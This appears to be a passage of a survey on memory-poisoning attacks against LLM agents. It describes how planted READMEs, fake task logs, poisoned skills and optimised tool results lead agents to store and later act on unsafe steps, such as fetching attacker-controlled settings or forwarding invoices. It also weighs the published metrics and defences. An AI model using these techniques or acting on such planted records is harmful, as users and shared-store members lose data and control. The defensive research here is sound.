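Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, attacked Data Interpreter, an agent in the open-source framework MetaGPT that analyses data by writing and running code. The agent keeps its successful tasks as examples for later ones. The attacker supplies a document the agent is likely to read, such as a code repository's README file. The document looks like ordinary usage notes but contains a block of code. When the agent runs it, the code builds a new memory store and saves it in a shared folder, where later sessions find it.

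The attack supplied all 110 records in the experiment's memory store. Of these, 100 made the store look healthy by giving sound advice, such as counting duplicate rows before removing them. The other 10 paired a common request with an unsafe shortcut, such as skipping a check and marking it as passed, and labelled the shortcut as validated and safe.

Data Interpreter searches its store in two ways. BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, ranks records by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Embedding similarity ranks them by meaning. The agent takes the top three from each list and combines them:

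Retr(q) = top 3 by shared words ∪ top 3 by embedding

Suppose the word search returns genuine records A, B and C, while the embedding search returns A, B and a poisoned record. The agent receives all four. The poisoned record gets in despite ranking low in the word search, because it needs a high rank in only one list.

Srivastava and He ran 12 handwritten queries on an agent using GPT-4o. The agent retrieved four records per query, and 23 of the 48 (47.9%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9.1% of the store. Srivastava and He credit the combined search for much of this, but they didn't test either search alone, and combining the lists also admits extra genuine records.

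### How much does the 47.9% prove?

The figure measures retrieval only. Srivastava and He write that the agent adopted the unsafe shortcuts but don't report how often. The sample is also small. The 48 retrievals come from 12 queries, so they aren't independent, and even if they were, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 34% to 62%.

The choice of queries is a bigger problem. About half of them ask for the shortcut, for example by telling the agent to bypass failing data checks or to upload data without approval. A good search should return a record about bypassing checks when a user asks how to bypass them. If the agent then skipped the checks, the user's request would explain it as well as the poisoned record would. A fairer test would use requests that don't mention a shortcut and compare the agent's behaviour with and without the 10 poisoned records. It would also mix those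 records with the agent's own history instead of 100 records that the attacker wrote.

The attack also requires the agent to run code from a document. An attacker who can make it do that could often steal files or install something directly, without poisoning its memory. Srivastava and He left out another experiment because they thought it was too strong to assume that the agent would run a document's commands word for word, but their main attack depends on a similar assumption. They describe their set-up as close to one in which the attacker knows the system's internals, because the attacker knows which files the agent will read.

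*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) adapted MemoryGraft to agents that turn experience into skills and used it as a baseline for its own attack. The adapted attack's success rate in causing the intended errors ranged from 12.2% to 55.1% across six combinations of software and test. These errors were wrong answers to benchmark questions, not unsafe actions, so the rates are only indirect evidence of what the original attack would do.

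### False precedents that the agent writes down itself

MPBench, Dash and colleagues' benchmark that checks memory after one session and behaviour in the next, includes a version of this attack called false precedent insertion, which requires no code from the attacker. A file contains what looks like a log of a finished job, with the task, the steps and a successful result. In one example, the log describes setting up a data pipeline, and one step fetches the settings from an address the attacker controls. The agent saves this as a past procedure and may fetch from the same address the next time it sets up a pipeline.

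The table also includes the related attack on skills. The last column multiplies the two rates.

| Attack and agent | Written to memory | Later behaviour changed, if written | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| False precedent, OpenClaw | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% |
| False precedent, Hermes | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| Poisoned skill, Hermes | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |

On OpenClaw, a false precedent was about seven times as likely as a plain false fact to get through both stages, mostly because the agent stored it more often. Perhaps a finished job looks more worth keeping than a stray statement. On Hermes, the two were about equally likely to get through.

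A change in behaviour in these tests could be an action, a tool call or just an answer that reflects the planted record, so in some of the successful attacks the agent may have recommended the unsafe step without taking it. These results are still better evidence than MemoryGraft's that agents act on invented successes, because the agent wrote the record itself and Dash and colleagues then checked how it behaved.

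### When the false success becomes a skill

When Hermes turns a finished task into a skill, the skill can include steps that an attacker inserted into the task along with the legitimate ones. Dash and colleagues tested 240 such cases. The agent was less likely to write a poisoned skill than a false precedent, but much more likely to act on the skill. This fits their view that skills are the most damaging kind of memory to corrupt.

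Dash and colleagues also expect a poisoned skill to become harder to remove over time, though they argue this from Hermes's design and did not measure it over repeated revisions. Hermes refines its skills after using them, and it treats any step that ran without an error as a step that works. Fetching a file from the attacker's server usually runs without an error, so each use seems to confirm the bad step, and later revisions may add steps that depend on its output.

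In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how many planted records it takes to produce a bad skill. Their main target was SkillClaw, which collects sessions from many users and writes shared skills from them. The attacker, one of those users, contributes records of spreadsheet tasks in which a harmful step appears to have been necessary for success. With 3 planted records among 30, the harmful step entered the skill in 546 of 600 trials. In a separate test, one planted record in 30 succeeded in only 5 of 25 trials, two succeeded in 21, and three succeeded in all 25. Several records that agree look more like a reliable pattern than a single odd record does.

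How the records described the success also mattered. The step entered the skill in all 25 trials when the records presented it as the reason the task succeeded, but in only 8 of 25 when it simply appeared at one point in the record. On Trace2Skill, a system that analyses each record separately before combining the lessons, the rate was 369 of 600. These figures cover only whether the step was written into the skill, because the researchers used harmless stand-ins for the harmful steps and never carried them out. They also switched off SkillClaw's optional quality checks. On 100 ordinary spreadsheet tasks, an agent with a poisoned skill solved 20%, against 18% with no skill, so the skill still looked useful.

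Zhang and colleagues got much weaker results when they tried this attack and another, SkillJack, on two systems. Only 3 of 36 attempts put the complete harmful behaviour into a skill. The systems kept part of the behaviour in 9 attempts and rejected the other 24. The sample is small, and in the same paper's main tests the first attack's success rate ranged from 7.1% to 93.55%. Success seems to depend heavily on the system and on what the attacker wants it to learn.

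### Cleaning up after a poisoned skill

In *SkillJack*, a report from Tencent, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after a system turns a poisoned record into a skill. A language model acting as a safety judge flagged 98.5% of the poisoned records, but only 11.4% of the skills that a system called SkillX made from them.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect. SkillX made 264 skills from 65 poisoned records, or about four each, and some of those skills may not contain the harmful step. A second system, Anything2Skill, made 30 skills from the 27 records it accepted, or about one each, so that comparison is fairer. The judge flagged all of the raw records and 44.4% of the skills. Detection still fell by more than half, which suggests that records should be checked before the system summarises them.

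Ying and colleagues also deleted the original records to see whether the skills still worked. The system chose a skill that their detectors flagged as harmful in 10 of 25 tasks before the deletion and in 8 afterwards. Their claim that 80% of the attacks survive deletion is based on these counts, which measure which skill the system selected, not whether any harm followed.

Deleting the skill may not be enough either. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a loop that needs no attacker. A faulty rule shapes the agent's actions, the agent stores records of those actions, and it later derives the same rule from them. The links they found between earlier and later rules fit this account but don't prove it. They propose keeping the raw records, writing fresh guidance for each task and discarding that guidance afterwards. In all nine combinations of three models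 and three benchmarks, this did better than storing rules. They didn't test this method against an attacker, and a fabricated raw record would stay in the store.

### Would signing the agent's experiences stop this?

Srivastava and He propose that the agent should sign its own experiences, which they call cryptographic provenance attestation. The agent holds a private key in protected hardware. After it completes a task q by the steps R, and the environment confirms the result, the agent computes a signature:

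σ = Sign(H(q ∥ R), private key)

Here q ∥ R is the request and the steps joined into one text, and H is a hash function, which reduces the text to a short fingerprint. The agent stores the signature σ with the record. When it retrieves the record, it checks the signature with the matching public key and discards the record if the check fails. Changing even one word of the record would make the check fail.

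This would stop MemoryGraft as published, because the attacker's code writes records straight into a store but doesn't have the key. It works only if code run by the agent can't request signatures. Protected hardware stops an attacker from copying the key, but it doesn't by itself stop malicious code from requesting a signature. Srivastava and He have not built or tested the scheme.

A signature proves that the agent had an experience, but not that the experience was a good one to learn from. Suppose the agent follows a poisoned guide, fetches settings from the attacker's server and sets up a working pipeline. The agent signs the record because it did the task and the result passes the check. The table applies the same reasoning to the attacks in this section.

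| What the agent stores | Did the agent do the task? | Would the signature pass? |
|---|---|---|
| MemoryGraft's records | No | No |
| A false precedent that the agent copied from a file | No | Only if the agent signs everything it writes |
| A real task with a step from the attacker | Yes | Yes |
| A skill that the agent derived from such tasks | Yes | Yes, if the agent also signs its skills |

In the second row, the result depends on what the agent signs. If it signs only tasks that it carried out and checked, a story it read in a file gets no signature. But the agent would then have to discard its ordinary notes or keep them unsigned, and an unsigned note can still mislead it. The check can also fail. In an experiment left out of their main results, Srivastava and He used a script that only printed the messages the agent normally takes as signs of success.

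Chen and colleagues make the same objection for skills: "Authentic provenance is not trustworthy provenance." The victim's own system really did write the poisoned skill, so it passes a check on who produced it. They instead propose accepting a new skill only if at least three users and three distinct groups of records support it, with no single source supplying most of the evidence. In a pilot, this rule blocked all 25 poisoned skills that came from one source and accepted the one genuine example they tried. An attacker with several accounts might get past it, and it can't help an agent that serves only one person.

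### Real successes can teach the wrong lesson

Signing is weakest against attacks in which every record is true. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) had an ordinary user give the agent correct solutions to unusual problems, using methods that fail on normal ones. Each solution came with a warning of terrible consequences if the agent didn't use the method. When the agent reflected on these cases, it turned them into general rules. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, accuracy fell from 98.86% to 28.57% on mathematics questions and from 93.14% to 69.43% on medical questions. In a test of tool use it fell only from 100% to 96.49%, but the agent needed more than twice as many steps.

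Wang, Lou and their colleagues argue that agents examine outside text more critically than rules they derived themselves. If so, signing those rules could make matters worse, because a signature would make a bad rule seem even more trustworthy.

SkillPoison uses only the agent's own verified successes. The attacker picks 15 tasks in which a behaviour was correct and adds notes that credit the success to that behaviour. The system then treats the behaviour as correct for every task. The table gives the accuracy of agents with the resulting skills, before and after the attack, on two systems running DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

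| Test | AutoSkill | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 94.00% → 24.00% | 92.00% → 13.00% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 80.00% → 57.62% | 78.57% → 3.81% |
| Writing data-analysis code | 53.57% → 44.05% | 53.57% → 35.95% |

The first two tests use yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would get about half right. An accuracy of 3.81% means the agent applied the wrong rule almost every time. The attack's success rate ranged from 17.86% to 95.71% over the six cases, and the paper's abstract gives only the highest. The tests also let the attacker choose all the records the system learned from.

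When Zhang and colleagues removed the added notes on AutoSkill, accuracy on the first test was 96.00%, about the same as without an attack. A signature covering the whole record, notes included, would therefore block this version of the attack on that test. On the coding test, accuracy without the notes was still only 45.24%, so most of the damage there came from the biased selection of genuine records, which a signature can't detect.

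*MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on how agents form memories, separates three kinds of attack. Content poisoning controls the text that enters the memory store, evidence poisoning gives the agent fabricated records to learn from, and scope poisoning leads the agent to apply a rule too widely. Signatures address the first two, as long as the agent signs only what it did and checked. To address scope poisoning, the memory would have to state the conditions under which an approach worked, and the agent would have to check them before using the approach again.

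## How do the attack families differ in what they plant, the access they need and what counts as success?

The four families differ in what they plant, the access they need and what has to happen afterwards for the attack to succeed. Access matters because signing records stops an attacker who writes them into the store, but not one who gets the agent to write them. The table describes the best-known attack in each family: AgentPoison, MINJA, the sleeper poisoning of Pulipaka and colleagues, and MemoryGraft.

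| | Trigger | Query-only | Outside content | Fabricated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker plants | Worked examples containing a chosen phrase | An ordinary question with reasoning that swaps one person or item for another | A false fact, preference or rule | An account of a finished task with an unsafe step |
| Who writes the record | The attacker | The agent, while answering the attacker | The agent or its memory manager, while serving the victim | The attacker's code, or the agent in later versions |
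| What the attacker must control | The store, and usually the phrase in a later query | An account on an agent with shared memory | A page, document or email that the agent reads | A file that the agent reads, and for MemoryGraft code that it runs |
| What the victim must do later | Send a query containing the phrase | Ask about the chosen person or item | Ask about a related topic | Request a similar task |
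| Main weakness | The retriever | Imitation of examples | The decision to write | Trust in past success |
| Whom it harms | Anyone whose query contains the phrase | Any user of the store who asks about the chosen term | Usually one user | One user, or everyone who shares the store or skill |

Each attack family depends on more than the main weakness it exploits. For example, the records MINJA plants still have to rank highly in a search, and a false preference has no effect until the agent retrieves it.

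The families also overlap because they are defined by different features. MINJA stands out for the access it needs, AgentPoison for how it activates and MemoryGraft for what it plants. If an agent copies a false account of a finished task from a web page into its memory, the attack belongs to both the outside-content and the fabricated-success families.

### What an attacker gives up with less access

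An attacker with write permission chooses every word of the record, so *AgentPoison* (2024) can rely on an exact trigger that maps to an otherwise empty region of the embedding space. Without write permission, an attacker needs a trigger that survives a model's rewriting. The trigger attack in *MemPoison* does this with a trigger that looks like a name, whereas AgentPoison's triggers almost never worked after Mem0 processed them.

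An outsider can regain some control over the wording by ordering the agent to save a particular sentence. But Dash and colleagues found that filters catch explicit orders more often than statements that read like ordinary content.

A MINJA attacker can't write the record either but, unlike someone who poisons a web page, can read each answer and see whether the agent has accepted the false link. Having an account also lets the attacker choose when to attack. Some systems give older records less weight, which Dong and colleagues expect to weaken memory attacks in general. They argue, without testing it, that this would weaken MINJA less because the attacker can send the queries just before the victim uses the agent.

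A drawback of planting records directly is that they may be easier to detect. AgentPoison's records are easy to retrieve because they form a tight group far from the others, and someone inspecting the store's embeddings might notice that group. MINJA requires less access, yet its records are harder to find. Dong and colleagues found that they were mixed in with genuine ones, so a simple similarity filter could not separate them.

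The number of people harmed depends mostly on who shares the memory store. In a shared store, one set of poisoned records can affect everyone who asks about the chosen term. Sharing also lets attackers interfere with each other. Dong and colleagues ran MINJA on a store that an earlier MINJA attack had poisoned. For one pair of patients, the second attack's success rate was 30%, compared with 50% on a clean store. For one pair of drugs, it was 70%, compared with 86.7%.

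An attack through outside content usually reaches one user's memory at a time. But the passage that Pulipaka and colleagues designed is reusable, so an attacker who got it onto a popular page could poison many users' memories without knowing anything about those users.

### Why the headline success rates can't be ranked

Researchers use the term "attack success rate" for different events. For example, suppose someone runs one attack 100 times. In each run, the agent reads poisoned text in one session. In the next session, the victim asks a related question and the agent retrieves three records.

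In 10 of 100 runs, the agent does what the attacker wants as soon as it reads the text. In 80 runs, it stores a poisoned record. It retrieves that record in 40 of the later sessions and acts on it in 20 of those. The table applies published measures to these runs.

| Work | What the measure counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPBench, "attack success rate" | Runs that left a poisoned record in the store | 80 / 100 | 80% |
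| MPBench, "retrieval success rate" | Changed later behaviour, among runs with a successful write | 20 / 80 | 25% |
| MemoryDojo, "attack success rate" | Attacker's goal achieved in the poisoned session | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| MINJA, "attack success rate" | Later answers that follow the attacker's reasoning, among all test questions | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| InjecMEM, success after retrieval | Attacker's chosen reply, among cases with a retrieved record | 20 / 40 | 50% |
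| MemoryGraft, poisoned share | Poisoned records among all retrieved records | 40 / 300 | 13% |

Three of these measures have the same name but give 80%, 10% and 20%. A reader who saw only those figures might think they came from three attacks of very different strength.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that follows agents over many sessions, differs most from the others in how it measures success. Its "attack success rate" excludes everything after the poisoned session, and it reports later effects separately. With one memory system, Graphiti, the optimised attack had a success rate of 4.3%, but the agent pursued the attacker's goal in at least one later session in 30.1% of runs. It did so in only 9.3% of later tasks, because each run contained several tasks and counted as affected if any one of them was.

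The studies also differ in whether they count ordinary mistakes as successes. Dong and colleagues exclude them by looking for the attacker's specific reasoning in each answer. AgentPoison's question-answering test counted any wrong answer, including those the agent would have given without an attack.

The attacks also differ in the effort and starting access they require. MINJA's average success rate of 76.8% and AgentPoison's end-to-end average of 62.6% don't show which attack would work better on a given agent. The MINJA attacker sends dozens of messages per target, while the AgentPoison researchers place between 2 and 20 records directly in the store. MINJA's figure includes the effect of failed writes, while AgentPoison's assumes that every write succeeds. The models, tasks and goals also differed.

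Lin and colleagues warn that the success rates in their table of attacks are "not directly comparable". The table lists AgentPoison's attack success as at least 80%, but that figure matches only its retrieval rate.

Running several attacks in the same set-up, as Zang and colleagues did, gives a fairer comparison, but the ranking still depends on how well they adapted the competing attacks.

### Multiplying the stages

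When a study reports its write, retrieval and use rates separately, the reader can multiply them to estimate end-to-end success. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates from Pulipaka and colleagues, in that order, give

behaviour goals: 0.642 × 0.91 × 0.69 ≈ 0.40

agent actions: 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.037

The use rates of 69% and 60% are fairly close, but one attack would succeed about 40% of the time and the other under 4%. Almost all of the difference comes from Claude's refusal to store instructions about actions.

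The same calculation for all six models gives these results. The write rates are for the assistant saving its own memories, and the later queries are on a related topic.

| Model | Behaviour, written | Behaviour, all stages | Action, written | Action, all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 39% | 97.0% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 50% | 91.5% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 40% | 6.5% | 4% |
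| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 66% | 67.0% | 57% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 67% | 81.0% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 78% | 88.5% | 67% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest write rate for behaviour goals but comes fourth once the other stages are included. Claude and GPT-5.4 end up almost level, and the uncertainty in each stage is too large to rank one above the other. Using the low ends of the published confidence intervals and then the high ends gives a range of 31% to 52% for Claude and 28% to 52% for GPT-5.4.

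These products are approximate because Pulipaka and colleagues measured retrieval and use on records they had placed in the store themselves. When they ran all the stages together, no model exceeded 73.9% for behaviour goals or 66.0% for actions, so the highest products, 78% and 79%, are too high. A likely reason is that a model's own wording of a record is harder to retrieve than the researchers' wording. Zang and colleagues found that planted text was harder to retrieve after a memory writer had processed it.

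The estimates also depend on how often the user asks about the planted topic. If one in ten later queries were on that topic, Claude's 40% would become about 4% of all later queries, since unrelated queries almost never activate the record. But the record stays in the store, so each related query gives the attack another chance.

For MPBench's conditional commands, multiplying the storage rate by the combined rate of retrieval and use gives 0.76 × 0.9276 ≈ 0.70 on Hermes and 0.6789 × 0.1379 ≈ 0.09 on OpenClaw. The two agents stored the poisoned content at similar rates, so nearly all of the gap arose after storage. A developer would need to know whether OpenClaw failed to look up the record or found it and ignored it, but MPBench doesn't distinguish the two because it measures retrieval and use together.

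Averaging rates before multiplying them can also mislead. Dash and colleagues report averages across both agents of 50.46% for writing and 41.05% for later influence, which multiply to about 21%. But multiplying the rates for each kind of attack and then averaging gives about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes.

### Other ways to classify the attacks

Other researchers classify the same attacks differently. An example from Yang and colleagues helps compare these classifications. An email falsely presents forwarding outgoing invoices to a certain address as the user's preference. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the preference could leak every later one.

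Dash and colleagues would classify this attack by which of their four routes the preference took into memory. An email that orders the agent to remember the preference uses an explicit instruction, while one that only states it relies on a standing policy to save useful information.

Dash and colleagues connect these routes to nine weaknesses: two in the model, two in the wording of prompts and five in the surrounding software. This helps a developer decide what to repair. For example, a summarising prompt that ignores the source of its material needs rewriting, while an agent that stores records without any check needs a new component. But their scheme doesn't cover AgentPoison or MINJA as published, because it excludes attackers with write permission and stores with several users.

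In a survey from April 2026, expanded in November, Lin and colleagues follow a memory record through six phases: writing, storage, retrieval, execution, sharing, and forgetting or rollback. They cross these phases with four security objectives: integrity, confidentiality, availability and governance (accountable control over what enters, changes and leaves memory). The invoice email damages integrity when the agent stores the false preference and confidentiality when it forwards an invoice.

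Unlike the four families, this scheme covers what happens after someone discovers the attack. Deleting the false preference may leave copies in summaries or search indexes. Lin and colleagues' LinEra system makes everything derived from a deleted source unreadable. On ten test conversations, forgetting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the system had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had worked through four messages at a time. With whole-session summaries, the deletion roughly halved the system's score on questions about the conversations. Thorough cleaning can therefore erase much of a user's genuine memory, which is a loss of availability.

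The *MemPoison* benchmark, which is separate from the attack of the same name, sorts its 1,227 cases by how the harm arises. A record may be harmful on its own, harmful only in combination with others, or dormant until a particular context activates it. The invoice preference is harmful on its own. An attacker could get the same effect with two notes that each look harmless, one saying that invoices go to the company archive and another giving a false address for the archive. In the benchmark's tests, consistency checks before storage stopped many attacks of the first kind but did not reliably stop the other two. The classification shows why checking records one at a time isn't enough, but it doesn't distinguish between attackers with different access.

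OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, has one broad category for memory poisoning, ASI06, or "Memory and Context Poisoning", which AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* describes. The category helps a company make sure its security review includes memory, but it is too broad to help choose a defence, because it covers attacks by both an intruder with access to the database and a stranger who can only send an email.

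Conference slides from OWASP (2026) are more specific and list five forms of corruption: poisoned retrieval, poisoned context and summaries, gradual bias, trigger-based backdoors, and spread between agents. AgentPoison fits both poisoned retrieval and trigger-based backdoors, but MINJA doesn't clearly fit any of the five. The table at the start of this section has no separate family for gradual bias or spread between agents.

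A University of Calgary study of gradual effects tracked how agents with memory behaved over time, instead of recording only whether each attack eventually succeeded. It used 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, each a sequence of steps taken by an agent. In an article for The Conversation, republished by the South African technology site Stuff, one of the researchers calls the four types of attack studied chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift.

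Some attacks looked much like normal behaviour for most of the interaction. Slow drift and backdoor triggering in particular could pass checks of individual steps until their effects appeared. An agent could also behave more suspiciously at one stage and less so at the next, before the attack took effect. The article supports testing agents over longer periods, but it gives no figures for how often this happened, so it doesn't show how much a short test would miss.

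Timing affects how to read the success rates above. MPBench tests one follow-up session with a question related to the planted record. That suits the invoice preference, which should take effect the next time the user sends an invoice. An attack that shifts the agent's judgement a little in each session could fail this test and still cause harm months later.

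## How does the design of the memory system change the outcome?

Two agents can read the same poisoned page and end up with different memories, because memory systems differ in what they store, how they rewrite it and what they return for a later task. Yang and colleagues built the MemoryDojo benchmark to measure how much these differences matter, running the same model and tasks on five open-source memory systems: A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora.

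### One poisoned tool result and the sessions after it

MemoryDojo contains 155 trajectories. Each is a series of sessions, and in each session the agent does one task in office work, travel planning, banking or posting on Slack. In 93 trajectories, all the tasks come from one of these four areas. Another 31 mix the areas and run for up to 60 sessions. The last 31 repeat the mixed trajectories but start with a memory full of ordinary conversations.

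In each session, the system retrieves records for the new task, the agent works on it, and the system updates its memory. The attacker's text appears only once, at the end of one tool result and usually in the first session, so it can influence later sessions only through memory. The attacker tries to make the agent take a simple test action, such as sending a certain email, transferring $10 to a certain account or recommending a certain hotel.

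Yang and colleagues define two measures of reach:

reach per trajectory = trajectories with at least one affected later task / all trajectories

reach per later task = affected later tasks / all later tasks

A task is affected if the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Suppose there are ten trajectories with ten later tasks each. If the attack affects one task in every trajectory, it reaches 100% of trajectories and 10% of later tasks. If it affects all ten tasks in a single trajectory, both figures are 10%.

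The researchers first used general-purpose poisoned texts, then had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, rewrite them over several rounds for each memory system. GPT-5.6-Sol received a description of how the system stores and retrieves records, along with feedback from practice tasks on whether the text had entered memory, been retrieved later and changed the agent's behaviour. Each cell in the table gives the rate before and after this optimisation, across the 93 single-area trajectories with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent.

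| System | Written | Retrieved in later tasks | Followed once retrieved | Later tasks affected | Trajectories affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% → 97.8% | 89.8% → 93.4% | 23.4% → 47.1% | 21.0% → 44.0% | 45.7% → 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% → 100% | 33.4% → 30.6% | 23.2% → 30.4% | 7.8% → 9.3% | 24.7% → 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% → 95.7% | 64.9% → 72.2% | 23.6% → 64.1% | 15.3% → 46.3% | 16.7% → 50.5% |
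| Mem0 | 60.8% → 77.4% | 56.7% → 71.7% | 13.9% → 29.3% | 7.9% → 21.0% | 14.5% → 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.8% → 98.9% | 86.2% → 92.8% | 23.6% → 32.1% | 20.4% → 29.8% | 38.7% → 66.7% |

The write rates are generous, because a surviving fragment of the attacker's text counts as a success.

### Where each system keeps or loses the poison

Mem0 loses the most at the writing stage, because the attacker's text is sometimes among what it drops when it extracts facts.

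Graphiti stores poisoned text but doesn't retrieve it. It keeps each session's text and turns the session into a graph of entities and their relations, but a search returns only short facts about those relations. In one banking trajectory, the store held the attacker's text word for word, but the search results didn't include it.

A-MEM and Memora return poisoned content most often. A-MEM saves each session as a note and links it to related notes. When a note matches a query, A-MEM also returns the notes linked to it. Memora extracts facts, as Mem0 does, but links each fact to the session it came from. In one case, a harmless fact matched the query, and Memora also returned the poisoned session linked to that fact.

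Letta places a small core memory in every context and also has stores that it searches. Poison in the core memory is therefore present in every later task, whatever the user asks for. This probably explains why, before optimisation, the attack affected similar shares of Letta's trajectories (16.7%) and later tasks (15.3%). The attack rarely took hold, but when it did, it seems to have affected most of the later tasks. Graphiti had more affected trajectories but only half as many affected tasks.

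Optimisation mostly increased how often the agent followed the poison, not how often the system retrieved it. The optimised texts also worked better through memory than on first reading on all five systems. On A-MEM, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 19.4% of the sessions where it first read the text and in 44.0% of later tasks.

The outcome also depends on the model. Yang and colleagues reused the optimised texts with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. Reach per later task was lowest in Graphiti with every model, at 0.3% to 9.3%, and never fell below 23% in A-MEM or Memora. In Letta it ranged from 4.9% to 46.3%. With GLM, Letta returned the poison for every later task, but the agent acted on it only 15.1% of the time.

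The search method can matter within a single system. *MemPoison* tests Mem0 with embeddings alone and with embeddings plus keyword search. With GPT-5 and a store of 500 ordinary records, attacks that planted a single openly false record succeeded 11.8% of the time with embeddings alone and 33.2% with the combination. The higher rate fits the observation about MemoryGraft that a poisoned record needs to rank high in only one of two lists. The agent also did better on clean tasks with embeddings alone in all six set-ups tested.

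### How poison spreads into new records

Poison can move into new records. MemoryDojo leaves retrieved records out of the session log that goes to memory, so the system doesn't copy old records directly. But if the agent retrieves the poison and carries out the attacker's goal, the log describes that action, and the system may store the description as a new record. A system can also rewrite an existing record to include the poison.

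Depending on the system, 18% to 40% of the later tasks that retrieved poison got at least some of it from such newer records before optimisation, and 37% to 63% did afterwards. Yang and colleagues suggest that several records with the same message look like an established requirement, which makes the agent more likely to comply. The causation could also run the other way, since an agent that complies more often leaves more records of having done so.

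Deleting the original record may not remove all the poison. In 13.3% of the later tasks where A-MEM returned poison from the optimised attack, all of it came from records newer than the original. For Graphiti, the share was 17.5%.

### What fifty sessions of ordinary history do

Most agents in real use have a longer history than a few test tasks provide. For the last 31 trajectories, Yang and colleagues filled each memory with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation, or roughly 500 messages, before introducing the poison. The table compares the same mixed tasks without and with this history, using the optimised texts in both conditions.

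| System | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Trajectories affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% → 38.0% | 8.2% → 4.7% | 46.8% → 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% → 5.3% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25.0% → 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% → 7.9% | 14.3% → 0% | 37.9% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% → 19.4% | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32.3% → 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4% → 44.2% | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60.5% → 45.2% |

Mixing the areas reduced the reach per later task even without the history, because a planted banking instruction rarely affects a travel task. Adding the history reduced the reach further on every system, mainly because the poison competed with more records.

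Memora reports that the attack affected 5.3% of later tasks and 45.2% of trajectories, and the two figures are consistent. Memora ran each of the 31 trajectories with four different goals, which makes 124 runs with about 21 later tasks each. The attack affected roughly 138 of some 2,600 later tasks, spread over 56 runs, or two to three per affected run. A user who looked at one task at a time would rarely notice anything, even though nearly half of the runs included at least one harmful action.

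Letta's reach per later task went from the highest to zero. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influence what the system promotes to its core memory. Another of their tests supports this. When the poison arrived halfway through a single-area trajectory instead of at the start, Letta's reach per later task fell from 46.3% to less than 7%, while Mem0's rose slightly, from 21.0% to 25.0%. So for some systems, an agent is much easier to poison when its memory is new.

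A larger store alone weakens poisoning attacks but does not stop them. On Mem0 and MemGPT, the *MemPoison* benchmark found that increasing the history from 50 to 500 records reduced attack success by 11 to 25 points, but the attack still succeeded in 39% to 44% of cases. Accuracy on clean tasks also fell by 1 to 8 points, because the extra records crowd out useful records as well as poisoned ones.

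### Why Hermes was more exposed than OpenClaw

Dash and colleagues compared two complete agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. On average across the attack classes, Hermes wrote the poison to memory in 66.67% of cases, and 64.70% of those records influenced a later session. For OpenClaw, the figures were 34.25% and 17.40%. The Hermes averages include attacks on skills, which the researchers could not run on OpenClaw, but the averages without those attacks are almost the same (68.3% and 65.3%).

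Dash and colleagues attribute the difference in memory writing to Hermes's looser rules. Its standing instructions lead it to save information more often, and it condenses its memory after 2,200 characters, a limit that an attacker's text can easily reach. The looser rules matter most when the poison contains no command, because the model then has to decide that the content is worth keeping.

The difference in later influence comes from how the agents load memory. Hermes loads its whole memory into every session, so any poisoned content is present whether or not the agent looks for it. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw reads memory only when the model calls a search tool. This is true of its searchable notes, but its file of lasting facts also loads at the start of a session. The agents also differ in several features at once, so comparing them doesn't show how much each one contributes.

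Letta also loads part of its memory into every context, yet the attack had no effect once the store was full of ordinary history. This suggests that automatic loading is most dangerous when poison can easily get into the part that loads. Stricter rules for writing to memory would help Hermes more directly, and Dash and colleagues call them the simplest first line of defence. The drawback is that the agent remembers less, and such agents are useful on long projects because they remember a lot.

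### What checks on single records miss

*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups memory defences by whether they act before the system stores a record, when it retrieves one, or just before the agent uses it. The text detectors and stricter system prompts covered earlier can belong to the first group. A memory system can also compare a new record with those it already holds before storing it.

The *MemPoison* benchmark tests such checks on ten models and three kinds of store. Of its 1,227 cases, 353 involve a record that is harmful on its own, 253 involve records that are harmful in combination, and 621 involve a dormant record, such as one that takes effect only in a month-end report.

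One of the defences is a consistency check, which compares a new record with each trusted record and computes

risk = min(1, 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u)

Here, a is the overlap in wording, s indicates a mismatch in details such as web or email addresses, and u indicates wording that announces a change, such as "replace" or "switch". The check rejects the new record if its highest risk exceeds 0.58. The table applies the formula to an example adapted from the benchmark, in which an attacker wants software sent to the wrong server. The values of a, s and u are invented.

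| New record | a | s | u | Risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The production server has switched to the attacker's address | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | Rejected |
| There are two deployment environments | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | Stored |
| The newer environment is faster | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | Stored |
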